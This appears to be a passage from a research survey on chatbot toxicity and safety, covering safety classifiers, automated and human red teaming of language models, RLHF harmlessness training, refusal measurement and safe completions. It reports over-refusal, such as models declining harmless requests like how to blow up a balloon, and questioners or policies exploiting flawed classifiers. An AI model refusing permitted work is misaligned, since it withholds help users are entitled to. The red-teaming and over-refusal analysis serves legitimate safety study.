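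For the final test, people judged each system's replies to 180 hostile conversations. Others read pairs of ordinary conversations and picked the bot they would rather talk to.

| System | Acceptable replies to hostile users | Preferred over plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| With a classifier from the 2019 study | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
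| With a newer classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| With a classifier trained on the hostile conversations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, with a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Trained to change the subject, no classifier | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |

None of these preferences differs significantly from an even split. This matters because a bot that evaded every message would be inoffensive but useless. The safety gains are large, except for the last 2.2 points from the topic classifier, which reflect a drop from ten failures to six and could be due to chance.

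The bottom row comes closest to modern refusal training. Wherever a classifier flagged a conversation in the training data, Xu and colleagues replaced the reply with a change of subject, so that the bot would learn to decline by itself. A separate classifier protected users better, but unlike a classifier, the trained behaviour could not simply be removed from a published model. A version that learned to give the apology instead was less popular than plain BlenderBot, 40% to 60%.

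The trained bot was also too cautious with rougher material, a problem researchers later called over-refusal. It changed the subject in 66% of its replies to Reddit threads, although a similar filter had flagged only about 30% of the Reddit training examples.

### What a stock reply declines

The topic classifier covered politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, sex and relationships. A bot can discuss any of these without being rude, but its medical advice might be wrong and dangerous. The ordinary safety classifier flagged only 9.6% of the messages from conversations on these subjects, so the team needed a second classifier for risks that had little to do with offensive language.

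One test conversation came even closer to a malicious request. The user said he went to the park to see whether he could take people's belongings while they weren't looking. Plain BlenderBot answered "That sounds like a lot of fun", while the protected version suggested talking about Cheetos. Plain BlenderBot's answer contains no insult, but it approves of theft.

The stock reply was an early refusal in the sense that the bot declined to go on, but it gave no reason and was the same whether the user had used a slur or described a crime. The lack of a reason wasn't necessarily a flaw. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which evasion was the most effective response to an abusive user, leading to less further abuse than confronting the user or asking for an explanation.

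The classifier still missed some failures. In one exchange with no obvious warning sign in either message, a user asked about the bot's least favourite country, and the protected version replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

### Agreeing with an offensive comment

A bot can also give offence by agreeing with an offensive comment. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, each reply to 2,000 Reddit threads. Five crowd-workers per thread labelled which comments were offensive and which earlier comments each comment agreed with.

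Reddit users agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they replied to but only 13% of the harmless ones, probably because people who dislike an offensive comment tend to ignore it, so those who reply are more likely to be sympathetic. Models trained on such threads pick up the same pattern. The two models tested were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one.

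DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. DialoGPT wrote 179 offensive replies, compared with GPT-3's 389. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's. The filtering apparently led DialoGPT to be offensive without swearing, which made its remaining offensive replies harder to detect. Baheti and colleagues' best classifier had an F1 of 0.67 on GPT-3's replies and 0.49 on DialoGPT's.

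Another experiment trained DialoGPT further on selected replies and compared it with BlenderBot on 250 offensive threads. Two people judged each reply, and a third settled disagreements.

| Bot | Plausible replies | Agrees with the offensive comment | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| BlenderBot | 91.2% | 26.0% | 13.6% |
| DialoGPT, trained further on safe and neutral replies | 77.2% | 17.2% | 18.4% |

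BlenderBot was the least offensive and agreed most often, typically with phrases such as "I know right?" But a third of DialoGPT's replies made no sense, and a nonsensical reply can't really agree with anything. If every agreeing reply was plausible, DialoGPT agreed in 33% of its plausible replies and BlenderBot in 29%. BlenderBot may therefore have agreed more often overall only because more of its replies made sense.

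The results also complicate the idea that agreeing with an offensive comment is offensive. Crowd-workers had labelled about 91% of Reddit users' agreeing replies as offensive, but at least 12% of all BlenderBot's replies agreed with an offensive comment and didn't count as offensive, so the judges evidently applied a different standard.

Training a chatbot only on safe replies can make it agree with offensive comments more often. According to the team's automatic classifiers, further training on safe replies cut DialoGPT's offensive replies from 30% to 16% but raised its agreement with offensive comments from 14% to 18%. Agreement fell only when the training replies were neutral as well as safe, but human judges found just ten fewer agreeing replies out of 250, a difference that could be due to chance.

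Baheti and colleagues criticise bots that stop talking whenever a classifier flags the user's message, because classifiers raise many false alarms. They would prefer a bot that can disagree politely. The ToxiGen tests in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* showed that newer models still had difficulty with hostile statements.

### Test questions written by a model

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The term comes from American military simulations in the 1960s, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). The Facebook studies relied on crowd-workers to attack the bots, which limited how many questions a bot faced.

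In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to test another. The target was Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters, and only a handwritten prompt made it act as a chatbot. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. The team trained the classifier on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. They had found Perspective API inaccurate for this purpose because it didn't take the earlier conversation into account.

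In the simplest version, the second copy continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million different questions, and the classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's answers, or 18,444. Only about 2.3% of the copy's questions were offensive themselves, compared with 36% of those from the Facebook crowd-workers. Even if every offensive question from the copy had received a flagged answer, they would account for about 11,500 of the flags, so at least 6,900 flagged answers followed inoffensive questions that an ordinary user could have asked.

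Three other methods used these failures to find more. One added successful questions to the list as examples, choosing a question $x$ with answer $y$ in proportion to

$$e^{\,r(x,y)/0.1}$$

where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the answer is offensive. A question whose answer scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one whose answer scored 0.1. The second method trained the questioner further on the successful questions. The third used reinforcement learning, with a reward of

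$$-\log(1-r(x,y))$$

An answer with a score of 0.5 gives the questioner a reward of 0.69, and one with a score of 0.99 gives 4.6, so questions that provoke unmistakable abuse are rewarded most. A penalty for moving too far from the original model was meant to keep the questions varied. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the answers were offensive, but the questioner repeatedly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". With a slightly stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those from the crowd-workers.

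These percentages measure how often the search found failures, not how often users would encounter them. They also depend on the classifier's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 flags would be false alarms. When a classifier makes many such errors, Perez and colleagues recommend treating the answers it flags as candidates for further checking.

Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it rewards anything that raises the score, including questions that exploit the classifier's mistakes. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a later study of the same approach, lists a successful attack on a Llama 2 chat model. The question was how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. The model replied politely that cats can't be friends with people, and the classifier gave this reply a toxicity probability of 0.987.

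### Longer conversations

Perez and colleagues also generated whole conversations and found that one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely. They recommend ending such conversations early. Xu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with human attackers. In their 14-message conversations, each further message raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15%, so the odds rose roughly fivefold between the bot's first reply and its last ($e^{0.14\times 12}\approx 5.4$).

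The two teams explain this differently. Xu and colleagues think that people gradually worked out the weaknesses of the bot they were talking to. Perez and colleagues' result suggests that the conversation itself contributes, since language models tend to continue in the tone of the preceding text. Both explanations could be true, and neither experiment separated them. The problem also affects newer models. Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models became much more vulnerable as conversations grew longer, and tests with a single message in English badly underestimated the risk.

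### Requests for help with harmful acts

The automated method is not limited to toxicity, because Perez and colleagues could replace the offensiveness classifier with any program that recognised a failure. They also found answers that leaked private training data or gave out real hospital phone numbers as the chatbot's own, which can happen without any rude language.

Human red teams also widened their aims. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes 38,961 attacks by people who tried to provoke insults but also asked for help with harmful acts. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to less obvious, nonviolent but unethical statements, which a toxicity detector isn't designed to catch.

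The attackers tested models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), each in four versions. The first was a plain language model, and the second was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third generated several answers and returned those that a separate model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the original form of preference training.

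Only the version trained with human feedback became harder to attack as its size increased. The other three showed no clear trend, even though the largest models had about 19 times as many parameters as the smallest. Jain and colleagues later found no consistent effect of size on toxicity in chat models, but their web prompts mostly tested how a model continues a text, not whether someone can trick it. Resistance to attack also doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model could, as with BlenderBot, resist every attack by evading every question.

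### How InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions

Preference training wasn't originally aimed mainly at toxicity. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make GPT-3 do what users asked. The result was InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote example answers, on which the team trained GPT-3. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the reward model $r$ minimises

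$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the reward model in effect assigns a 73% probability to the human choice, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that earn high rewards. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

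Ouyang and colleagues measured toxicity by having both Perspective and human raters score the models' continuations of RealToxicityPrompts. When they told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the overall improvement in toxicity as small.

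All three results make sense for a model that had mainly learned to follow instructions. It was polite or abusive as requested, with no strong tendency toward either. But when Deshpande and colleagues tested ChatGPT without a persona in 2023, it declined most requests for toxic text.

### Harmlessness as a trained preference

Anthropic made harmlessness a separate training goal. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting two sets of comparisons, which *Constitutional AI* (2022) also summarises. For the first set, crowd-workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. The team then reversed the choices in the second set so that training favoured the less harmful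 answer.

Because the team kept the two sets separate, they could train one model on the helpfulness data alone and another on both sets. The second model was significantly more harmless. In one version of the process, the team updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week with new human judgements, much as Dinan and colleagues had retrained their detector after each round of attacks.

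The assistant learned from the workers' choices only through the reward model's scores, so it could learn to exploit mistakes in those scores, just as Perez and colleagues' questioner could exploit a faulty classifier. Developers commonly limit this by penalizing movement away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly with the square root of this divergence, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times as much divergence.

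*Constitutional AI* later replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. People had to read less harmful text as a result, but the quality of the training then depended on how well that model could recognise harm.

These projects kept much of the older toolkit. InstructGPT's developers still prompted the model with half-sentences from the web and scored the toxicity of its output with Perspective. Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on the hostile conversations that Facebook had collected. Anthropic's method of generating several answers and keeping the least harmful resembles the output filters that Welbl and colleagues tested, and its crowd-workers attacked the model much as those who talked to BlenderBot had. The main change was that people compared two answers to the same prompt instead of labelling a single text as toxic, so a polite refusal could rank above an equally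 polite answer that helped with a crime.

Harmlessness in this sense includes toxicity but is much broader. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contains a typical set of instructions for a model that judges answers. The judge checks whether an answer is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives important advice carelessly, and it gives a single yes or no for all three. A model can therefore improve its harmlessness score by insulting people less, refusing more malicious requests or adding warnings to its medical advice, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

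## Toxicity detectors and safety classifiers compared on the same data

Safety classifiers compare requests and answers with a written list of harms. Companies use them to screen conversations with chatbots, and researchers use them to measure how well safety training works. Some researchers have also used Perspective's toxicity score to measure this, and Hartmann and colleagues criticise them for not acknowledging that the score measures something else.

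Let $x$ be a request, $y$ the model's answer and $\pi$ a written policy. A toxicity detector computes a score from the answer alone, while a safety classifier scores either the request or the request and answer together, under the policy:

$$t(y)\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad s_\pi(x)\ \text{ or }\ s_\pi(x,y)$$

A detector that scores only the reply, without the prompt $x$, makes errors that training cannot fix. "I agree!" is harmless in reply to a remark about nice weather and hateful in reply to a claim that Jews control the world's finances. The detector gives both the same score, so no threshold can classify both correctly.

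| | Toxicity detection | Safety classification |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | The wording of one text, usually the model's output | A request, or a request and its answer, under a written policy |
| Usual cause of failure | Chance, when one of many sampled continuations turns abusive | A malicious user, when the model gives the help requested |
| Wanted behaviour | A milder continuation | A refusal |
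| Usual metric | Expected maximum toxicity or toxicity probability | Share of malicious requests refused, or of answers that are harmful |
| Typical error | Flagging harmless swearing or identity terms, and missing polite contempt | Flagging a harmless request that resembles a malicious one, and missing harms that the policy omits |

The columns overlap in practice. Many of the people who attacked BlenderBot were trying to provoke insults, and most safety policies include hate speech.

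### A written list of harms

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. The team first wrote a policy with five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The policy grades some categories by severity. Under hateful content, it separates calls for violence against a group from derogatory stereotypes, and explicitly allows neutral mentions of a group and hateful remarks quoted for commentary.

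The classifier gives a text eight scores, one for each main category and each of the three most severe subcategories. Developers can run it on requests and on answers, but it scores each text separately. It also has no category for help with fraud or drug dealing. It is therefore somewhere between a toxicity detector and a full safety classifier.

Harmful text was even rarer in OpenAI's traffic than personal attacks had been on Wikipedia. Only 0.017% of sampled prompts contained hateful threats. To find more examples, the team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which texts people label next. They picked some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way broke the policy, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

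Training on examples from real traffic greatly improved the classifier's detection of hateful content. On OpenAI's traffic, a classifier trained on public data had an area under the precision-recall curve (essentially average precision) of 0.417 for this category. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from the traffic itself raised it to 0.843.

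The team also compared the finished classifier with Perspective on several collections, using the same measure.

| Test data and label | Perspective | OpenAI's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test set, hateful | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's test set, violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Jigsaw's comments, toxic | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Jigsaw's comments, threat | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Jigsaw's comments, identity hate | 0.66 | 0.69 |
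| Tweets, hate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Stormfront posts, hate | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because a random guesser's score depends on how common harmful text is in each collection. Each classifier mostly did best on data labelled according to its own maker's definitions. The tweets and the posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, are fairer tests of hate speech detection because neither company labelled them. OpenAI's classifier led on both by three to five points. OpenAI's policy has no toxicity category, so the team had to choose the nearest match, and the classifier's lower score for toxicity in Jigsaw's comments isn't really a failure.

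### Judging the question and answer together

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) labelled whole exchanges by their risk. They took malicious questions from earlier collections, including Anthropic's red-teaming data, and had Alpaca 7B, an early open chat model, answer each one several times. The larger version of the dataset has 16,851 questions and 99,734 different question-answer pairs. Each pair received 3.3 labels on average, and 55% of all the labels were "unsafe".

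The raters checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violations and drug abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Under the raters' instructions, an answer can remove the risk of a dangerous question. The "I agree!" example comes from these instructions, where the reply is classed as unsafe because it doesn't challenge the prejudice. An answer that says drunk driving is illegal but then advises the user to drive slowly is also unsafe, even though it is polite.

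Foul language alone could still make a pair unsafe, because the hate speech category includes it. The instructions don't treat a pair as unsafe just because it contains a false statement. For example, they class a wildly inaccurate account of an election as safe because the error doesn't affect anyone's safety, legal position or morals.

Two raters agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.7% of the time. With 55% of labels unsafe, raters guessing at random would agree about 51% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is

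$$\frac{0.817-0.506}{1-0.506}\approx 0.63$$

This is higher than the 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia, although openly malicious questions may be easier to judge. At first, the raters made a single judgement of harmlessness and disagreed with the researchers so often that much of the data was unusable. Breaking that judgement into clear categories, using 14 yes-or-no questions, raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

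Ji and colleagues tested existing detectors on answers from four chat models to 140 malicious questions, ten per category. The question-answer pairs were also rated by people, GPT-4 and a classifier trained on BeaverTails. As its policy would lead one to expect, OpenAI's classifier flagged none of the two Alpaca models' answers about terrorism, privacy violations or drugs and weapons, although people, GPT-4 and the BeaverTails classifier each rated at least half of them harmful. Perspective also gave low scores to harmful answers about terrorism, drugs, animal abuse and nonviolent but unethical acts.

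Perspective and OpenAI's classifier also raised false alarms. All three judges rated GPT-3.5's answers to questions about sex as safe, but Perspective flagged some of the exchanges. OpenAI's classifier flagged one of GPT-3.5's ten exchanges in this category and two of the ten from Vicuna, another open chat model.

The false alarms may reflect the questions rather than Perspective's misjudgment of the answers. The team scored each question and answer together, so an explicit question could raise the score of an exchange that ended in a polite refusal. Perspective's scores also fell when harmless text surrounded the offending words, so a longer refusal could hide a toxic question. Scoring the question, the answer and the pair separately would have shown where each error came from. The missed harms are better evidence that Perspective misjudged the answers, because including a malicious question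 should have made those harms easier to detect.

### Prompts from real users

Malicious questions written for a test are often blunter than what people type into a chatbot. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna in March and April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the messages and found 7.1% toxic. The label covered both offensive language and attempts to trick the chatbot into producing it.

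The table shows how well several detectors found the toxic messages. The last three rows are for copies of RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, that the team trained on different datasets.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6% |
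| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw's comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| RoBERTa trained on RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

Perspective's figures are consistent with it flagging 11 messages, 10 of them correctly, in a test set with about 365 toxic messages. HateBERT, a detector trained on abusive posts, found far more toxic messages, but its precision was slightly lower than that of flagging messages at random. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences between social media, where people post opinions, and chatbots, where they ask questions and give instructions that can sound friendly whatever they ask for.

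The threshold also explains part of Perspective's low recall. Lin and colleagues used 0.7, in line with Jigsaw's advice, but noticed in a trial that toxic messages tended to score higher. To save work, they counted any message that scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading it. In the trial, this cutoff would have missed only one of 48 toxic messages.

That threshold cleared 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages and left 39% for people to read. If it caught 98% of the toxic messages there too, the precision of treating the rest as toxic would be

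$$\frac{0.98\times 0.071}{0.39}\approx 0.18$$

Perspective could therefore find nearly all the toxic messages if people also checked between four and five harmless ones for each toxic one. That makes it useful for choosing which messages to label, but it would be a very poor automatic filter for a chatbot.

The team also tested whether the chatbot's reply helps to classify the user's message. RoBERTa had an F1 of 72.1% from the message alone, 63.3% from the reply alone and 72.6% from both, so the reply added almost nothing. But the labels describe the user's message, so this experiment doesn't show whether a safety classifier should look at replies. A toxic message may get a safe reply, and a classifier can't detect that from the message alone.

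### Perspective and Llama Guard on the same text

*Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a version of Llama 2 that classifies the safety risks of requests and answers. Its categories are violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances and self-harm. Jain and colleagues ran it on the English part of their PolygloToxicityPrompts tests and compared its scores with Perspective's.

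The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.78, so each accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. Jain and colleagues conclude that toxicity and unsafety are related but distinct, and that safety classifiers may not capture the full range of toxicity.

The correlation probably depends heavily on the prompts. Llama Guard sorted the English prompts in the full collection as follows:

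| Category | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Safe | 16,551 |
| Sexual content | 7,823 |
| Violence and hate | 351 |
| Criminal planning | 60 |
| Controlled substances | 32 |
| Self-harm | 12 |
| Illegal weapons | 1 |

About 94% of the prompts that the safety classifier labeled unsafe were sexual. Jain and colleagues had selected the prompts by their Perspective scores, and many of the toxic ones came from crude pornographic pages, which both tools tend to flag. Only 105 prompts fell under crime, drugs, weapons or self-harm, the subjects on which a polite text is most likely to be unsafe. The correlation between the two tools could be much lower on malicious requests like those in BeaverTails.

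The texts on which the two tools disagreed most show what each one misses. Llama Guard gave a calm passage about buying marijuana seeds a score of 0.93, while Perspective gave it 0.08. A diary entry full of swearing, about a terrible day at school, scored 0.93 on Perspective and 0.01 on Llama Guard. A profane rant about Christmas got scores similar to the diary entry's.

Jain and colleagues say that Perspective is better at detecting explicit toxicity, hate speech and derogatory language. These examples only weakly support that, since the diary entry attacks nobody in particular and the Christmas rant mainly shows how strongly Perspective reacts to swearing. They do show that researchers who switch to Llama Guard when Perspective closes won't be measuring the same thing, and could fail to notice if a model started swearing at its users.

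In another example, a bland invitation to click a link followed a pornographic prompt. Llama Guard scored the example 0.97, while Perspective scored the invitation 0.02. The disagreement makes sense if Llama Guard also received the prompt, because the invitation isn't rude on its own but is part of a pornographic advertisement.

### How studies count refusals

A refusal has almost no toxicity, so refusing more often can lower a model's average toxicity score. A 2021 evaluation of GLaM, a Google language model, counted an empty continuation as having zero toxicity, so a model that wrote nothing would have had a perfect score. In *HateBench*, Shen and colleagues removed refusals before testing the detectors. Safety tests instead report refusals as the main result.

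GPT-3.5's answers in *HateBench* and in the replication by Becker and colleagues show how much the choice matters. In the first study, GPT-3.5 gave 1,079 hateful answers, 422 harmless ones and 335 refusals. In the second, it gave 455 hateful answers, 338 harmless ones and 1,043 refusals. (The replication lists 355 refusals for the first study, but only 335 fits the total of 1,836.)

| Measure | *HateBench* | Replication |
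|---|---|---|
| Hateful share, refusals removed | 72% | 57% |
| Hateful share, refusals counted as harmless | 59% | 25% |
| Refusal rate | 18% | 57% |

GPT-3.5 seems to have improved modestly when refusals are removed, but its share of hateful answers fell by more than half when refusals are counted as harmless. Both results are correct. Removing refusals shows what the model writes when it does answer, which researchers need for testing a detector, while keeping them shows how often someone who asks for hate speech will get it.

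Neither measure shows whether the refusals were justified. GPT-5-nano refused 1,521 of its 1,836 prompts, or 83%, although half of all the prompts asked for something positive or neutral about a group. It must therefore have refused at least 603 harmless requests. However, two-thirds of the prompts were placed inside jailbreaks, and only 306 positive or neutral prompts came without one. That is close to the 315 harmless answers the model gave, so it probably answered most of the plain, harmless requests and refused nearly everything else. Refusing a harmless request inside an obvious attack is a much smaller fault than refusing a plain one.

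Even refusals can be hard to recognise. Becker and colleagues checked 100 GPT-4 answers by hand and found 17 refusals that GPT-5-mini had labelled as harmless answers. GPT-4 may therefore have refused a few hundred more times than the 1,137 counted in the replication.

*WildGuard* (2024) tries to solve these problems with a classifier that judges three things separately: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The paper compares the classifier with ten open safety tools on ten public datasets and a new one. It reports that the classifier significantly outperforms those tools and matches or beats GPT-4 on all three judgements, but acknowledges that the classifier will still let some harmful content through.

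Suppose a chat model receives 100 malicious and 100 harmless requests. It refuses 80 of the malicious ones, gives harmful help with 12 and answers the other 8 safely, perhaps by explaining why the plan is dangerous. It also refuses 15 harmless requests. Its failure rate on the malicious requests is 20% if researchers count every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, and 12% if they count only harmful answers. Neither figure includes the 15 unnecessary refusals, so researchers must report them separately. A toxicity detector could miss all 27 mistakes, both the harmful answers and the unnecessary refusals, if they were worded politely.

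### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A chat model that refuses a harmless request because of its wording makes a similar mistake to a toxicity detector that flags harmless text because it contains "gay" or "Muslim". *XSTest* (2023) tested chat models on safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and several leading models of the time refused many of them. The paper attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted too strongly to words and phrases associated with danger.

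One setup of Llama 2 failed to answer when asked how to blow up a balloon, smash a ball or hammer in a tack, and described the questions as not meaningful. Another setup of the same model answered readily. A program that looked only for apologies would miss this kind of refusal.

The likely cause is similar to the one that Dixon and colleagues found in early toxicity detectors. If most training requests with "blow up" are malicious, a model that refuses whenever the phrase occurs will usually be correct. But *XSTest* measured the models' behaviour without varying their training data, so it can't prove that refusal training caused the errors in this way. It also found that changing the system message could make models more or less cautious, but not consistently enough to ensure safety without unnecessary refusals.

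Markov and colleagues had more direct evidence for OpenAI's classifier because they could examine its training data. An early version classed the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. The phrase appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful. To find other such phrases, the team removed tokens from each training text until the classifier's score dropped below 0.8. On average, this cut a text from 722 characters to about 16, so a short fragment was evidently enough to produce a high score. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, which suggests that the classifier usually relied on the right part of the text.

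The team also tried to reduce bias against particular groups, since earlier versions had classed even the words "black women" as hateful. They wrote pairs of sentences with the same insult but different subjects. "Latinos are selfish" was labeled hateful, while the same sentence about a black blanket was labeled harmless. Neither a group's name nor the insult alone then predicts the label, so the classifier has to consider them together. Adding 69,000 artificial sentences of this kind raised the score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The finished classifier could still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to texts containing "her".

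A chat model's developer could try the same remedy by adding harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words to the training data. A detector that wrongly flags identity terms mostly penalises text about minorities, while a chat model that wrongly refuses requests containing "kill" inconveniences anyone who asks how to kill a weed or a computer process. Refusals can also affect minorities more, though. Haq and Saldías found that models refused more often after users described themselves as Black.

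### Policies supplied with the text

OpenAI's 2022 classifier learned its policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means labelling new examples and retraining. Markov and colleagues, who built it, acknowledge that no single policy suits everyone. For example, their policy classifies "I will kill you" as violence, but a publisher of crime novels would want to allow it.

Some newer classifiers take the policy as part of their input. OpenAI released one in 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard, and *CoPE* (2025) presents a small language model for content labelling that users can steer. In the notation above, the policy moves from the classifier's weights to its input:

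$$s_\pi(x,y)\quad\longrightarrow\quad s(x,y,\pi)$$

The publisher and a school could then use the same classifier with different rules. The quality of the results still depends on how clear those rules are. Ji and colleagues' raters disagreed about what made an answer harmless until the team broke the question into specific categories. A language model given an equally vague policy would probably be inconsistent too.

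The replication of *HateBench* is a rough test of this approach, because GPT-5-mini worked from written instructions and had no special training for the task. It matched the F1 of the best trained detector. It found more of the hate speech but raised more false alarms, with a precision of 0.817 compared with 0.892.

GPT-5-mini was also more accurate for some groups than others, with an F1 of 0.959 for samples about Christians but 0.754 for Asian people, 0.761 for Black people and 0.771 for non-binary people. Some of the difference may come from how blunt the hate speech about each group was. Still, giving the classifier written instructions didn't make it equally accurate for every group. Perspective had also done best on samples about Christians.

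### Safe completions

Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to help. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Someone who asks how burglars open a certain lock may be a burglar or a worried homeowner. If the model can only comply or refuse, it risks helping a burglar or turning away a homeowner.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's *safe-completion* training, which is based on the safety of the model's answer rather than the user's request. The model first learns from example answers to reason about written policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers according to how severe the harm is and rewards helpful ones, including those that help indirectly by suggesting a safer alternative.

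In a simplified example, the reward is helpfulness minus severity, each between 0 and 1. Full instructions for opening the lock have a helpfulness of 0.9 and a severity of 0.7, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal scores 0 on both. An answer that explains the lock's weakness in general terms and recommends a better one might have a helpfulness of 0.6 and a severity of 0.1, for a reward of 0.5. Training would favour the third answer, even though the model still doesn't know who is asking.

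The paper reports that safe-completion models were safer on dual-use requests and much more helpful than models trained to refuse, and that their remaining failures were less severe. Some of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The two differ in many other ways, so the paper's controlled experiments are better evidence that the training method caused the improvement.

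Ji and colleagues had already separated helpfulness from harmlessness in BeaverTails. Their raters ranked the answers to each question once for each quality, and the instructions put safe advice above a bare refusal on harmlessness. The team trained one model on each set of rankings. The first gives a reward $R$ for helpfulness, and the second gives a cost $C$, which is positive for unsafe exchanges and negative for safe ones. They then trained Alpaca 7B, whose weights are written $\theta$, with the objective

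$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-R(x,y)+\lambda\,C(x,y)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above zero, which makes safety count for more. Once the average answer is safe, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

GPT-4 rated the new model's answers more harmless than the original Alpaca's in 83% of comparisons and more helpful in 86%. For a model trained on a single combined ranking, the figures were 69% and 65%. Separating the two goals seems to help with both, although this evidence depends on GPT-4's ratings. The new model still helped with some malicious requests when its answers were sampled more randomly.

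*Safe-completion* training judges a model's output, as toxicity detectors do, but by the harm an answer could cause. It also makes refusal rates harder to interpret, since giving the homeowner general advice is neither a refusal nor a failure. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously shifts a model's internal vectors so that the model still declines unsafe requests, but explains why and suggests constructive alternatives.

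## Studies of what detoxification and refusal change inside a model

When a model stops writing abuse, its output alone can't show whether it has lost the ability to write it or still has the ability and rarely uses it. Researchers have therefore examined the vectors that models compute as they process text. They have mostly studied toxicity in base models and refusal in chat models.

### Directions and probes

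For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer uses and adds to. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 of these numbers per token. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number, used to compute a weighted sum. If the sum tends to be high for toxic text and low for harmless text, the weights form a toxicity direction.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such weights from labelled examples. With $x$ for the activations, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, it computes

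$$P(\text{toxic}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

Training the probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. Suppose the probe used just two activations and learned the weights 2 and −1, with $b=0$. A text with activations 1.5 and 0.5 would get a total of 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% probability of being toxic. A text with activations 0.2 and 1.4 would get −1, which corresponds to 27%.

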